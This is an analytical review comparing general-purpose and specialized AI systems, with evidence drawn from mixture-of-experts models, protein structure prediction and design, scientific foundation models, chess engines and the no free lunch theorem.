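Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including Yann LeCun, argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) that tasks sharing a network compete for capacity and pull its weights in different directions. They call mixture-of-experts routing "a technological acknowledgment of this limitation" and use it to support their broader case against general systems. In their view, models that appear general do best by specializing internally.

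Routing divides the computation, and different domains rely on largely different neurons. Lasy and colleagues cite work in which other researchers removed half of a model's experts and the model kept most of its ability to write code. If Lasy and colleagues' own explanation is right, the router also reduces interference by keeping some topics apart.

However, the experts mostly don't divide the work by task. An expert that handles both C++ commands and spices has no task in the sense relevant to choosing between one system and several. It also can't work alone, since it receives a vector from the middle of the network and returns a change to that vector. All the experts train together on the same objective, and every token passes through the same attention layers, where information from different subjects can combine. Judged by their shared weights and working state, these models are highly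 integrated. As Herbst and colleagues note, developers choose the design mainly because it takes less computation to run. Using only some of the weights on each token would save computation even if tasks never interfered with each other.

Researchers can train experts on separate domains before combining them in one model. For Branch-Train-MiX (2024), a team at Meta made copies of a 7B Llama 2 model and trained them separately on mathematics, code and Wikipedia. The team used the feed-forward layers of these copies and of the original model as experts, and averaged the attention layers. They then trained the combined model so that the router could learn to choose among the experts. The result again depended on joint training and shared attention layers.

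FlexOlmo (2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, keeps its experts more separate. Organizations that can't share their data each train an expert alongside a frozen copy of a public model. The institute can then combine these experts in one model without training them together, and an organization can later withdraw its expert. This is much closer to what Goldfeder and colleagues have in mind, because each expert has a known domain and can be removed. But the experts still rely on the public model's attention layers, and they work together only because each was trained alongside the same frozen model.

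The success of routing is good evidence against using one undivided block of weights for everything. It is little help in judging whether separate systems would do better, since almost all of the leading examples train their experts as parts of one model.

### Routers and teams made of whole models

A router can also choose between complete models. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT had a fast model, a slower reasoning model, and a router that chose between them based on the type and difficulty of the request, the tools it needed, and any instruction to think hard. Part of this system failed on the first day, which made GPT-5 seem much less capable than it was. Within days, OpenAI let users choose between the fast and reasoning models. In December 2025, *Wired* reported that the company had dropped automatic routing for people on its free and cheapest paid plans, who would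 get the fast model unless they asked for reasoning.

Both models were generalists. The router estimated how much computation a question needed rather than matching it to a specialist. OpenAI said at launch that it planned to combine the two models' abilities in one.

The first Qwen3 models from Alibaba's Qwen team, in April 2025, could answer directly or reason first, depending on a setting. In July the team announced that it would train separate models for the two modes to get the best quality from each. A month later, DeepSeek combined both modes in V3.1. By 2026 Qwen also had a leading model with both modes, since Tencent tested Qwen3.8-Max on translation with and without written reasoning. The modes probably interfered with each other in the early Qwen3 models, but later training seems to have made separate models unnecessary.

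Teams of agents divide the work further, with several models handling parts of a job and exchanging messages. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), by Kim and colleagues at Google and MIT, compared these teams with single agents across 180 combinations of models, tasks and team structures, keeping the tools, instructions and computing budget the same. On financial analysis, where agents could look into different questions at the same time, a team with a coordinator scored 81% higher than one agent. On a planning task in which each step depended on the last, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than one agent. Once a single agent could solve about 45% of the problems, adding agents usually helped little or made the results worse.

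The teams consisted of general models in different roles, so their gains came from dividing the work, not from specialized training. A team of specialists would have the same communication overhead, and its members would be less able to take over one another's work.

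## Proteins, scientific measurements and chess: the strongest cases for purpose-built systems

In a few fields, the leading systems are still those designed around a single task. The best known predict the shapes of proteins.

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Working out one shape in the laboratory takes months to years. Researchers had been trying for decades to predict shapes from amino acid sequences. DeepMind then entered AlphaFold 2 in CASP14, the 2020 round of a contest that uses newly solved structures the contestants have not seen. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, report a median error of 0.96 ångströms in the backbone's position, compared with 2.8 for the next best entry. For scale, a carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms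 wide.

### What DeepMind built into AlphaFold 2

Much of AlphaFold 2's design would be useless for any other job.

1. Software searches databases for related proteins and lines up their sequences. If two positions tend to change together over the course of evolution, they are probably close together in the folded protein, because a change at one often requires a matching change at the other.
2. The main part of the network maintains one table for the aligned sequences and another for every pair of amino acids. It updates both tables 48 times, passing information between them. The updates to the second table work on triangles. If A is 5 ångströms from B and B is 6 from C, then A and C can't be more than 11 apart, so the network uses two sides of each triangle to correct the third.
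3. A geometric module gives each amino acid a position and an orientation. All of them start at the same point, and the module moves them into place. Turning the whole protein around doesn't affect its calculations, so the network doesn't have to learn the same shape from every angle.
4. The network takes its own output as a new input and repeats the process a few times to refine the structure.

The loss is also specific to the task. It compares the predicted atoms with the true ones as seen from each amino acid's position and orientation. A loss based only on the distances between atoms would not penalize a mirror image of the protein, which has all the same distances but is wrong.

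AlphaFold 2 also depended on the structures of around 100,000 different proteins, which laboratories had spent decades determining. To get more training data, Jumper and colleagues used an earlier version of the network to predict the structures of about 350,000 other sequences, kept the predictions with the highest confidence, and trained a new network on those and the real structures together, which is a form of distillation. They also hid parts of the aligned sequences and trained the network to fill them in, an idea they took from BERT.

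### AlphaFold 3 covers more molecules with fewer special parts

AlphaFold 3 predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA, drugs and metal ions. AlphaFold 2's structure module was built for amino acids and can't represent most of these, so Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, replaced it with a *diffusion* model, a design already common in image generation. They added random noise to the positions of atoms and trained the network to recover the true positions. The network learns the lengths and angles of chemical bonds from removing a little noise, and the overall shape from removing a lot. To make a prediction, it starts from pure noise and removes it step by step. The new module has no built-in treatment of rotation, and the team could also drop the penalties that had kept AlphaFold 2 from producing impossible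 chemistry.

Before AlphaFold 3, removing most of the complexity of AlphaFold 2's geometric module had reduced the system's accuracy only modestly. This fits Sutton's argument that built-in knowledge matters less than its designers expect. But AlphaFold 3 kept the table of pairs and its 48 rounds of updates. It also kept the aligned sequences, though it processes them much less, and it is still less accurate on proteins with few known relatives.

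In all but one category, AlphaFold 3, the broader model, substantially outperformed strong methods that specialize in a single type of prediction. It was also more accurate than its predecessor on proteins alone. On 428 pairs of proteins and small molecules, it greatly outperformed traditional docking programs, which fit a small molecule into a protein, even though those programs had information from the solved structure. On RNA, it did worse than the best entry that had help from human experts.

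AlphaFold 3 was trained on many kinds of molecule, and some of its abilities peaked early and began to decline while others were still improving, so the team changed how often each type of example appeared. Its diffusion model also tended to produce neat structures for parts of proteins that have no fixed shape. Abramson and colleagues largely fixed this by adding predictions from AlphaFold-Multimer, a narrower system that shows such parts as long loops, to the training data. AlphaFold 3 is broader than AlphaFold-Multimer, but it is still specialized for molecular structure.

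Some newer predictors rely more on pretraining. In May 2026 Biohub, a research institute funded by Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan, released a set of protein models and a map of 6.8 billion proteins, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg's Biohub unveils AI "world model" of proteins* (2026). Its structure predictor, ESMFold2, uses the output of a language model with 6 billion weights that Biohub trained on billions of protein sequences, according to Hugging Face's *ESMC 6B*. Biohub kept the language model fixed while training ESMFold2.

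In *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026), Anthropic compared several predictors on 3,532 designed proteins, 391 of which had bound to their targets in the laboratory. The task was to rank the proteins that bind above the rest. On a scale where 1 is perfect, ESMFold2 scored 0.61 and AlphaFold 3 scored 0.55. A faster version of ESMFold2, which uses a single sequence without aligned sequences from related proteins, scored 0.62. Combining both versions with Protenix v2, another open model, gave 0.66. These scores measure how useful the predictors are for choosing designs, so they don't show which one predicts shapes most accurately. All of these predictors are specialized systems. General models do not yet seem to compete at predicting whole structures from sequences, and oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026) lists this as a weakness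 of the GPT-6 models.

### GPT-6 and the design of new proteins

Protein design can tolerate a much higher failure rate than structure prediction. A given sequence usually has one main shape, so a structure predictor that was right 11% of the time would be useless. A designer who wants a protein that binds to a target can choose among a vast number of possible answers and needs only one that works. If each design had an independent 11% chance of binding, a laboratory that tested 30 of them would find at least one binder about 97% of the time.

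General models have made more progress on design. In November 2026 OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that GPT-6 models can design protein structures and sequences using only reasoning and code. For one target, the model first proposed how the two proteins might fit together, then wrote and ran programs to explore shapes and amino acids that would support the fit.

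The protein company Onava made and tested the designs. In the first experiment, GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins meant to bind to five targets. Specialized models then supplied the amino acid sequences and helped choose which candidates to test. Of 322 designs, 35 (10.9%) bound, including 18 for one target and only one for another. 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026) notes that the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialized design model, reported a rate of 19%. The comparison is rough because success rates depend heavily on the targets and how a laboratory defines binding.

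In the second experiment, GPT-6.2 wrote new sequences for existing structures. It redesigned the binding loops of six small antibodies, and 128 of the 182 new versions (70%) still bound to their target. It also redesigned fragments of antibody drugs, and 179 of the 272 new versions (66%) still bound. This is easier than designing a binding protein from scratch, because the original already binds, but the general model did the part of the work that specialized models had done in the first experiment.

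OpenAI also compared its models with specialized ones in computer-based tests. In a test of building a protein around a fixed fragment, an unreleased OpenAI model succeeded 43.7% of the time, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion, while GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion. GPT-6.2 docked small molecules correctly about 93% of the time, compared with 50% for the specialized DiffDock-L. Some of these leads would probably be smaller against the newest specialized models, since RFdiffusion dates from 2023 and has had successors. OpenAI also acknowledges that its models may have memorized parts of some benchmarks.

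The reliance on specialized models to choose candidates matters because most designs fail. 金融界's *OpenAI称GPT-6无需专用生物模型可设计蛋白质结构，但筛选仍依赖专用模型* (2026) lists the structure predictors ESMFold2 and Boltz-2 among the models used for this. Without them, the laboratory would probably have had to test many more designs to find the same number of binders. Another approach is to train one model on both proteins and ordinary language, as Shanghai AI Laboratory and Tsinghua University did with *AMix-2* (2026). That model can design protein sequences and answer questions about proteins.

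### DNA, satellite images and time series

ESMFold2 depends on pretraining within one field. Developers have tried the same approach on other scientific data, often with less success. *Specialized Foundation Models Struggle to Beat Supervised Baselines* (Xu, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) tested it on DNA, satellite images and time series (measurements repeated over time, such as hourly electricity use). In each field, the paper compared models pretrained on large collections of unlabeled data with small ones trained only on the task at hand.

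For DNA and satellite images, the procedure began with two *convolutional networks*, an older design that slides small pattern detectors along the data. One program searched for the best number of neighboring points for each detector to cover and how far apart those points should be, and a second tuned the training settings. The procedure then kept whichever network did better on data set aside for this comparison. All of this never took much more computation than fine-tuning a pretrained model.

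The DNA benchmark has 18 tasks, such as finding the stretches that switch genes on.

| Model | Weights | DNA letters in pretraining | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nucleotide Transformer, human DNA | 2.5 billion | 20.5 trillion | 0.656 |
| Nucleotide Transformer, many species | 2.5 billion | 174 billion | 0.697 |
| Caduceus, the best pretrained model | 1.9 million | 35 billion | 0.725 |
| Convolutional network, standard settings | 2.0 million | none | 0.694 |
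| Convolutional network, tuned for each task | up to 10.5 million | none | 0.761 |

A standard convolutional network roughly matched a pretrained model more than a thousand times its size, and after tuning, it outperformed all the pretrained models. The comparison somewhat favors the small networks, because Xu and colleagues tuned them for every task but took the pretrained models' scores from earlier work, where the tuning may have been less thorough.

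The two Nucleotide Transformers also show that the variety of the pretraining data can matter more than the amount. The version trained on many species did better than the one trained on human genomes, with less than 1% as much data. Human genomes are nearly identical, whereas comparing species reveals which parts of the DNA have been preserved through evolution. AlphaFold 2 gets much the same information from aligned sequences.

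For satellite images, the tuned networks matched the latest pretrained models at classification. For time series, an even simpler method was enough. *Autoregression*, which is about a century old, predicts the next value as a weighted sum of the previous $p$ values:

$$x_t = c + \sum_{i=1}^{p} a_i\, x_{t-i}$$

Xu and colleagues used one statistical test to decide whether to model the values themselves or the changes between them, and another to choose $p$, the number of past values the model uses. Then they fitted the weights. The resulting models matched or beat every openly available pretrained model they tested, with at most a ten-thousandth of the parameters and data. Earlier researchers had found that a similar method did poorly, but they had limited $p$ to five, so a model of hourly electricity data couldn't use the value from the same time the day before. Xu and colleagues allowed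 $p$ to reach the longest history available, usually 512.

Newer pretrained models have made the most progress in time series. In 2025, models such as Amazon's Chronos-2 and Google's TimesFM-2.5 ranked above both standard statistical methods and networks trained on each dataset in GIFT-Eval, a large forecasting benchmark. A direct comparison with the long-history version of autoregression would be more convincing. Google DeepMind reported that its satellite-image model, AlphaEarth Foundations, had an average error 24% lower than the alternatives tested. Many of those tests provided few labeled examples, which is where pretraining should help most. In PANGAEA, a benchmark of satellite models, pretrained models did not consistently beat networks trained from scratch.

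Google DeepMind's AlphaGenome, one of the strongest newer genomics models, matched or beat the best existing models on nearly all of its tests of how mutations affect genes. It learned mainly from thousands of kinds of laboratory measurements, not by predicting missing letters in raw DNA. AlphaGenome is therefore good evidence for training on many related tasks together, but it doesn't contradict Xu and colleagues' findings on pretraining with unlabeled DNA.

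Xu and colleagues compared only specialist models, and those trained on a single task's data beat those trained on one field's data. The study included no chatbots, so its results are evidence against building specialists from a field's data, not against generalists. The results also provide little evidence about tasks with only a few dozen labeled examples, where a small network has almost nothing to learn from.

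### Chess: one learning method, separate networks

Only the learning method of DeepMind's AlphaZero (2017) was general, though AlphaZero is a common example of a general system. The method started with the rules of a game and a network with random weights. The network played against itself, using search to look ahead, and learned to predict the moves the search selected and the winner of the game. Better predictions then made the next round of search stronger. DeepMind trained a separate network this way for each of chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). The chess network couldn't have taken a Go board as input, because the games have different boards and moves. It learned from 44 million games against itself, and in a later match of 1,000 games it beat Stockfish, the leading conventional chess program, by 155 wins to 6, with the rest drawn.

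Stockfish later regained the lead by adopting some of the same ideas. Its developers added a small neural network in 2020 to judge positions, and in 2024 they removed the last of the hand-written rules for doing so. They trained the network partly on data from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modeled on AlphaZero. The network is small enough for Stockfish to examine millions of positions a second on an ordinary computer. By 2025 its rating on a leading list for chess programs was around 3,600. The highest rating any human has reached is 2,882, though the two scales are not directly comparable.

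General language models are far weaker. In August 2025 Google's Kaggle platform held a tournament for eight of them, without access to chess programs. OpenAI's o3 won the final against Grok 4 by four games to none. Magnus Carlsen, the world's top-rated player, estimated o3's strength at about 1,200, roughly that of a casual club player. Language models have improved greatly since then, and in February 2026 Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led Kaggle's chess rankings. The size of the original gap helps in judging what such gains mean. A player rated $d$ points below an opponent can expect to score

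$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{d/400}}$$

points per game, counting a draw as half a point. A language model that had gained 1,600 points since that tournament would play like a top grandmaster, at about 2,800. Against a program rated 3,600, it would still score only about one point in every 101 games.

Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, can play chess well, so the architecture does not explain the weakness. In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind trained a transformer with 270 million weights to imitate Stockfish's evaluations of positions from 10 million games. Without searching ahead, it reached a rating of 2,895 in fast online games against people. The training distilled one specialized system into another, which could only play chess.

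### General models that use specialists as tools

In all these fields, a specialist system can learn from a large stock of task data or, in chess, a perfect simulator, and its results can be scored precisely. Contest programming has exact scores too, but general models have overtaken purpose-built systems there. This is probably because programming problems and their solutions are both text, so broad pretraining covers much of what a model needs. Ordinary text contains far less about the positions of thousands of atoms or the best move in an unfamiliar chess position. GPT-6's results suggest that writing code can partly make up for this, since the model can calculate geometry it has trouble describing in words.

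Specialized systems are also worth keeping because they are faster. A language model that judged chess positions by writing about them would need far more computation per position than Stockfish. It makes more sense for the general model to run the specialized program and interpret the result, as Claude did with the proof checker Lean.

Shanehsazzadeh tested this arrangement on protein design. Two general models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview, received the names of 16 target proteins, access to rented processors and a prompt of about 16,000 words. Only a third of the prompt covered the science. The rest explained how to manage a long project, including how to divide work among copies of the model and stay within the computing budget. Without any human design decisions, Claude studied each target, chose where a new protein should attach, installed open-source design programs, and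 ranked 30 candidates for each target.

Ten specialized programs generated the shapes of the designs that went to the laboratory, and a version of ProteinMPNN, also a specialized program, wrote about 86% of the sequences. ESMFold2 and Protenix v2 provided the scores used to rank the designs. Two outside laboratories tested 1,320 designs for 15 targets, and 354 (27%) bound. Of the designs that Claude had ranked first, 49% bound. The sixteenth target protein clumped together and gave no usable results.

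This is well above the 10.9% that OpenAI reported, but the studies had different targets and tests, and OpenAI was testing what its model could do without design tools. Adaptyv Bio, one of the two laboratories, found that Claude's success rates were higher than those in its own design competitions. For the protein RBX1, 28 of Claude's 90 designs bound, compared with 9 of 245 in an open competition. But entrants in an open competition vary widely in skill and may not have used the same programs. Running the same programs from a fixed script, with the same budget, would show more clearly how much Claude's decisions added.

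The arrangement also depends on permission to use the specialized systems. Anthropic excluded AlphaFold 3's trained weights, the widely used modeling program Rosetta and the earlier protein model ESM3 from the project because of their licenses.

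## What the cases have in common and where they differ

In the protein-design project, Claude made the decisions and specialized programs did most of the designing, so supporters of either general-purpose or specialized systems could claim the result. Several other cases are just as hard to assign to one side. It helps to separate how broadly a system was trained from how broadly people use it.

| Case | Breadth of training | Sharing of weights | Breadth of use | Which side won | Main confounder |
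|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming and mathematics contests | Broad, plus reinforcement learning on checkable problems | One model for all subjects | Broad | Generalists, though contest tuning still helped weaker models | The general models were newer and had more training |
| Medicine and finance | Broad, plus professional text for the specialists | One model, sometimes with a search system | Broad, or one profession | Generalists on most exams, clinical tools in two studies of advice to doctors | Model size and age, and undisclosed base models |
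| Machine translation | From two languages to most of the web | From none to complete | Translation only, or many jobs | Generalists for most languages, specialists for some neglected ones | Model size, and specialists trained on automatic scores |
| Distillation | Broad, then one narrow task | None between finished specialists | One job | Specialists on cost, roughly even on accuracy | General models supplied labels or starting weights |
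| DeepSeek-V4 | Broad, then separate domains, then merged | Separate in the middle stage, complete at the end | Broad | One merged generalist | The controlled comparisons used much smaller models |
| Mixture of experts | Broad | Attention shared, experts partly separate | Broad | One model with internal division | Routing saves computation even without interference |
| Proteins, scientific data and chess | One field or one task | None between fields | One field or one task | Specialists, except in parts of protein design | General models had little comparable data |

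In the first six cases, nearly all the leading systems started with broad pretraining, including most of the distilled models that do only one job. The evidence is therefore clearer for training systems broadly than for using one system for many tasks.

### What predicts the winner

Seven cases can't establish the weight of six separate factors, and for each factor at least one case goes the wrong way.

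The first factor is how much data a task has of its own. Plentiful data should favor a specialist, and translation supports this most directly, since sharing one model mainly helped the languages with little data. Finance fits this pattern worst. BloombergGPT was trained on a huge archive of financial text and still did much worse than GPT-4 on financial arithmetic, though GPT-4 was probably trained with far more computation.

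General-purpose systems do better when a task shares structure with other tasks. The best evidence is that Kimi K3.1 Pro kept most of its hacking score after Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks. The DNA models fit this pattern least well. They did worse than small networks trained on a single task, so data from the same field evidently doesn't always contain the structure a task depends on.

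The amount of data in a field and the field's overlap with what general models already learn predict more together than separately. Chess and contest programming both have plenty of data, but only programming has heavy overlap, and it is the only one of the two where general models have overtaken the purpose-built systems.

A third factor is capacity, which affects how much a model loses by covering many tasks. In *MoEMB*, Cui, Mishra and colleagues (2026) measured this loss in models that turn images and text into lists of numbers for search. They fine-tuned three Qwen3.5 models, either on one group of tasks (image classification or image retrieval) or on the full mixture.

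| Base model | Specialists' average | Generalist's average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 66.9 | 63.9 | 3.0 |
| 9B | 70.5 | 68.6 | 1.9 |
| 35B mixture of experts, 3.1B active | 66.9 | 65.8 | 1.1 |

The 35B model stores far more weights than the 2B model but uses only slightly more for each token. The specialists scored the same with either model, while the generalist gained 1.9 points with the larger one, which suggests that the extra storage helped only the generalist because it had more to learn. The gap between the specialists and the generalist narrowed almost entirely in classification, where it fell from 4.2 points to 0.8. In retrieval it fell only from 1.9 to 1.5.

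Cui and colleagues blame limited capacity for the gap, because they found almost no gradient conflict between tasks (0.02 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1). But they measured gradients only at the model's output and in its router, and a low value doesn't rule out interference. Ding and colleagues found interference in reinforcement learning even though the gradients of the two domains barely conflicted.

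Kim (2026), in *Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models*, found a similar loss in networks that predict what will happen next in Atari games. The training data was about two hours of play from each of 26 games. In the four games compared at equal model size, a network trained on one game predicted it better than a network trained on all 26. But 26 separate networks contain 26 times as many weights in total, and in six games, bigger single-game networks did worse because they overfitted the small dataset. Once the 26-game network was large enough to fit its training data, making it bigger did not hurt its performance in any game.

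Of the seven cases, translation again fits the pattern best, because larger models eased the curse of multilinguality. The professional exams in Portuguese fit it worst, because specialized training kept its advantage as the models grew.

The number of queries matters because a specialist costs money before its first use and then saves money on each query. Distilled models support this most clearly. Search is similar because a company has to process every item in its collection as well as every query. Cui and colleagues report that an ordinary 2B model completed one text benchmark in 1.7 days, while a 2B model that reasons first needed about 431 days of processor time for the candidate items alone. DeepSeek-V4 fits this pattern least, because it handles short, repetitive jobs such as writing search queries itself instead of leaving them to a specialist.

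Frequent changes in the task should favor a general-purpose system. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) fine-tuned 14 language models to predict people's choices in psychology experiments. All 14 did better than the best untuned model on the kinds of experiment in the training data, but only three did on 18 new experiments. Among the distillation cases, the broader version of the classifier for regulatory documents similarly did only slightly better than an untuned model on unfamiliar categories. Contests fit this pattern least well, because NVIDIA's contest-tuned system beat every human contestant in 2026 even though the problems are new every year. The task hasn't really changed, though, if the same techniques solve the new problems.

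Exact scoring is the least reliable of the six. Specialists lead in chess and general models lead in programming contests, though both fields have exact scores. A score that a computer can check makes reinforcement learning easier for both kinds of system, so it favors the specialist only when general models can't use it equally well.

### The argument that specialists must win

Goldfeder and colleagues argue for specialists on more basic grounds. They take the "no free lunch" theorem to mean that a learning algorithm outperforms others by fitting a particular class of problems well. They also argue that energy is finite, and that if a system divides a fixed amount of energy among its tasks, the amount per task approaches zero as the number of tasks grows without limit.

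They also cite negative transfer, and add that planning across arbitrary environments is intractable in the worst case, whereas an agent built for a few environments can use their structure. They conclude that the AI that folds proteins should not also fold laundry. They argue that one system for both would probably predict protein shapes less well than a specialist, unless it "internally recovers specialization".

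That exception makes the claim harder to test. If one model matched both specialists by sending protein and laundry tasks to different experts within it, Goldfeder and colleagues could count the result as a success for specialization, even though the company that built it would have a single general model.

Some advocates of specialized systems accept Sutton's bitter lesson. They say developers will need to know less and less about proteins to build a good predictor, but the predictor will still benefit from concentrating on proteins. AlphaFold 3 supports the claim about developers' knowledge, because it dropped much of the special geometry in AlphaFold 2. It fits the claim about concentrating on proteins less well, because it covers many more kinds of molecule than AlphaFold 2 and is also more accurate on proteins alone. Its design changed as well, so the added breadth may not explain the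 better accuracy.

The argument from finite energy depends on how much training each model gets. Suppose each of ten tasks takes 100 units of training, and 80 of those units teach things that all ten tasks need. If every model gets 100 units, a specialist can learn its whole task, while a generalist that learns the shared material has only 2 units left for each task's remaining 20, so the specialist does better. But covering all ten tasks with specialists takes 1,000 units, while one generalist could learn the same material with $80 + 10 \times 20 = 280$. If the tasks share nothing, both approaches take 1,000. This example leaves out the larger network that ten tasks may require and the compute needed to run it, but it explains how specialists can win every comparison in which each model gets equal training and still need more training in total to cover many tasks.

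### What the no free lunch theorem covers

Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, gives the exact result for learning from examples. Let $f$ be the unknown function that relates inputs to outputs, $d$ the training data, and $\Phi$ the expected loss on inputs that are not in the training data. If every possible $f$ is equally likely, and the loss meets some common conditions, then any two learning algorithms $A$ and $B$ satisfy

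$$\mathbb{E}(\Phi \mid d, A) = \mathbb{E}(\Phi \mid d, B)$$

For example, suppose there are four inputs, each with the answer yes or no, and the training data give "yes" for the first three. Two functions fit the data, one with "yes" for the fourth input and one with "no". If they are equally likely, either prediction has a 50% chance of being right, so the first three answers don't help predict the fourth.

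Researchers often choose among algorithms by *cross-validation*, which means testing each one on data held back from training and keeping the best. Wolpert points out that keeping the worst would do as well, averaged over all possible problems. Researchers still keep the best because they don't believe that the problems people face are a uniform sample of all possible ones.

Nearly all possible problems are noise. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) make this precise in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* using *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that produces a given piece of data. At most about one in 500,000 random bit strings has a program at least 20 bits shorter than the string itself. Real datasets compress far more than that because they contain regularities, which a learner can exploit.

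Some of those regularities seem to occur in very different fields. Goldblum and colleagues rearranged tables of data on subjects such as airline delays into images, then used them to train networks designed for photographs. The networks learned to predict the labels, although the tables have no spatial pattern.

A matching theorem applies to search, where an algorithm looks for the input with the best value. Igel and Toussaint explain in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that all search algorithms do equally well on a finite set of equally likely problems only if the set is *closed under permutation*. In such a set, shuffling the values among the inputs always produces another problem in the set. For protein design, this would mean that every way of shuffling the binding strengths among the possible sequences was equally likely. Similar sequences would then be no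 more alike in binding than unrelated ones, and a designer could learn nothing from earlier tests.

Wolpert warns that an algorithm has to suit the problems that are likely to arise, and that knowing some problems are likelier than others isn't enough to identify a suitable algorithm. He also regards a preference for simple explanations as an assumption about the world that mathematics can't justify. Goldblum and colleagues support that assumption with evidence that both neural networks and real data lean toward simplicity, but their evidence is empirical rather than mathematical.

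A developer can't use these results to decide whether to train one general model or several specialized ones. The theorem compares learning algorithms, and a generalist and a specialist can use the same one. Goldblum and colleagues also used the same design for the networks they tested on tables, but they trained each network on its own dataset. Goldfeder and colleagues can't derive their case for specialists from the theorem alone. They also need their other premises, that resources are limited and that unrelated tasks compete for them.

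### General or universal

LeCun had already made part of this case on a podcast in 2025, where he called general intelligence an illusion and pointed out how badly people play chess compared with machines. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS" and Deepmind CEO Hassabis fires back publicly*.

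A universal intelligence would act well in every environment that a computer could simulate. Hassabis used "general" in a weaker sense, to describe a system whose design lets it learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He thought human brains and foundation models both come close to this, but granted that any finite system has to specialize to some degree in what it is learning.

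Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people are neither universal nor general in Hassabis's sense. Even if a brain could compute anything in principle, its limited memory, time and attention restrict it to a tiny fraction of possible problems. They argue that people feel general because they can't perceive what they are missing.

Both sides accept that a finite system can't do everything well, so much of the dispute is about which tasks to count. Human abilities cover a negligible share of all possible functions, and the same is true of any collection of specialists. But humans can do a considerable share of the tasks that anyone wants done. Goldfeder and colleagues themselves propose that AI should aim at useful tasks, which excludes most possible functions. Whether one model can do the useful tasks well then depends on what those tasks have in common and how large the model is.

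### When one model can match every specialist

A theorem in Dalla Riva's *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (April 2026) supports generalists. The paper treats a language model as a way of sorting situations in the world, keeping some apart and treating others as the same. If a model merges two situations that lead to different text, its predictions get worse. Its *excess loss* is how far its best possible predictions fall short of those of a model that keeps every situation apart. This loss can't be negative, and it is zero when the model makes every distinction the task requires.

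For $T$ tasks mixed in equal parts, a fixed way of sorting has an excess loss on the mixture equal to the average over the tasks:

$$\Delta_{\text{mix}} = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Delta_t$$

Excess loss is never negative, so a generalist whose average excess loss over a mixture of tasks is zero has zero excess loss on each task, and no specialist can do better. A specialist will do worse on another task if it merges situations that the other task requires it to distinguish.

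The guarantee holds only if the excess is zero, because the average can be small even when the model does badly on one task. With 1,000 tasks and an average excess of 0.001, the model could have no excess on 999 tasks and an excess of 1 on the last. An excess of 1 would typically cut the probability the model gives to the right token by a factor of about 2.7. If the last task were protein folding, Goldfeder and colleagues would be right about proteins even though the model was almost perfect on average.

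Zero excess is also hard to achieve when capacity is limited. Suppose a model reads about patients who may be children or adults and may have bacterial or viral infections. One task is to choose a dose, which depends on age, and another is to decide whether to give antibiotics, which depends on the infection. A specialist in either task needs to distinguish two kinds of patient, whereas a generalist needs to distinguish four. If the generalist can distinguish only two, a specialist will beat it on at least one task.

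If ten tasks each depend on a different yes-or-no distinction, and the distinctions are independent and evenly split, a specialist in one task needs to store one bit about each patient and a generalist needs ten. If all ten tasks depend on the same distinction, the generalist also needs only one bit. The capacity it needs therefore depends on how much the tasks share as well as how many there are. Dalla Riva points out that training on broader data can add to the distinctions a model has to make, so a bigger model with more data isn't necessarily closer to zero excess.

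The theorem is about the best predictions a model could make from the distinctions it draws. It does not guarantee that training will find the right distinctions, or that a real network will use them well if it does. Dalla Riva checked the theory with very small transformers trained on texts such as *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* in several languages, and offers only indirect predictions for commercial models.

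The two arguments are compatible because Goldfeder and colleagues describe what happens when tasks compete for too little capacity, while Dalla Riva describes what is possible with enough. They also classify mixtures of experts differently. Dalla Riva counts a mixture of experts as a single model because its weights stay fixed from task to task, while Goldfeder and colleagues take its routing as an admission that specialization works. How far real models are from having enough capacity remains an empirical question. In tests by Cui and colleagues, adding capacity closed more than half of the gap but not all of it, and Kim also concludes that scale has not yet eliminated negative transfer.

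### Biases in the record

In many of the published comparisons, the systems did not get equal amounts of data or training. *When More Planning Hurts* (2026) compares four small planning networks, each trained on one set of tasks, with a network trained on all four sets. On their own tasks, the specialists solved 67 of 96 problems and the shared network solved 69. On other tasks, the specialists solved 446 of 768 and the shared network solved 491. But the shared network trained on 5,760 data points, compared with 1,080 or 1,800 for each specialist, and for about three to five times as many steps. The paper warns more openly than most that these amounts are not comparable. The shared network's two-problem lead on the specialists' own tasks could easily come from the extra training, or from chance.

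Larger gaps can have the same weakness, as in the comparison of *Intern-S1-Pro* with a smaller biology specialist. The imbalance can also favor specialists, as when researchers tune a small model on a test's categories but only prompt the general model.

The choice of benchmarks probably favors generalists. Researchers can most easily share tests that consist of written questions with answers that are easy to grade, and language models can take such tests without modification. A program that uses a pump's vibrations to predict when it will fail has no comparable public test, so it rarely appears in these comparisons. A test's format can also limit which specialized systems are included. In the science benchmark by Han and colleagues, the need to process images had this effect.

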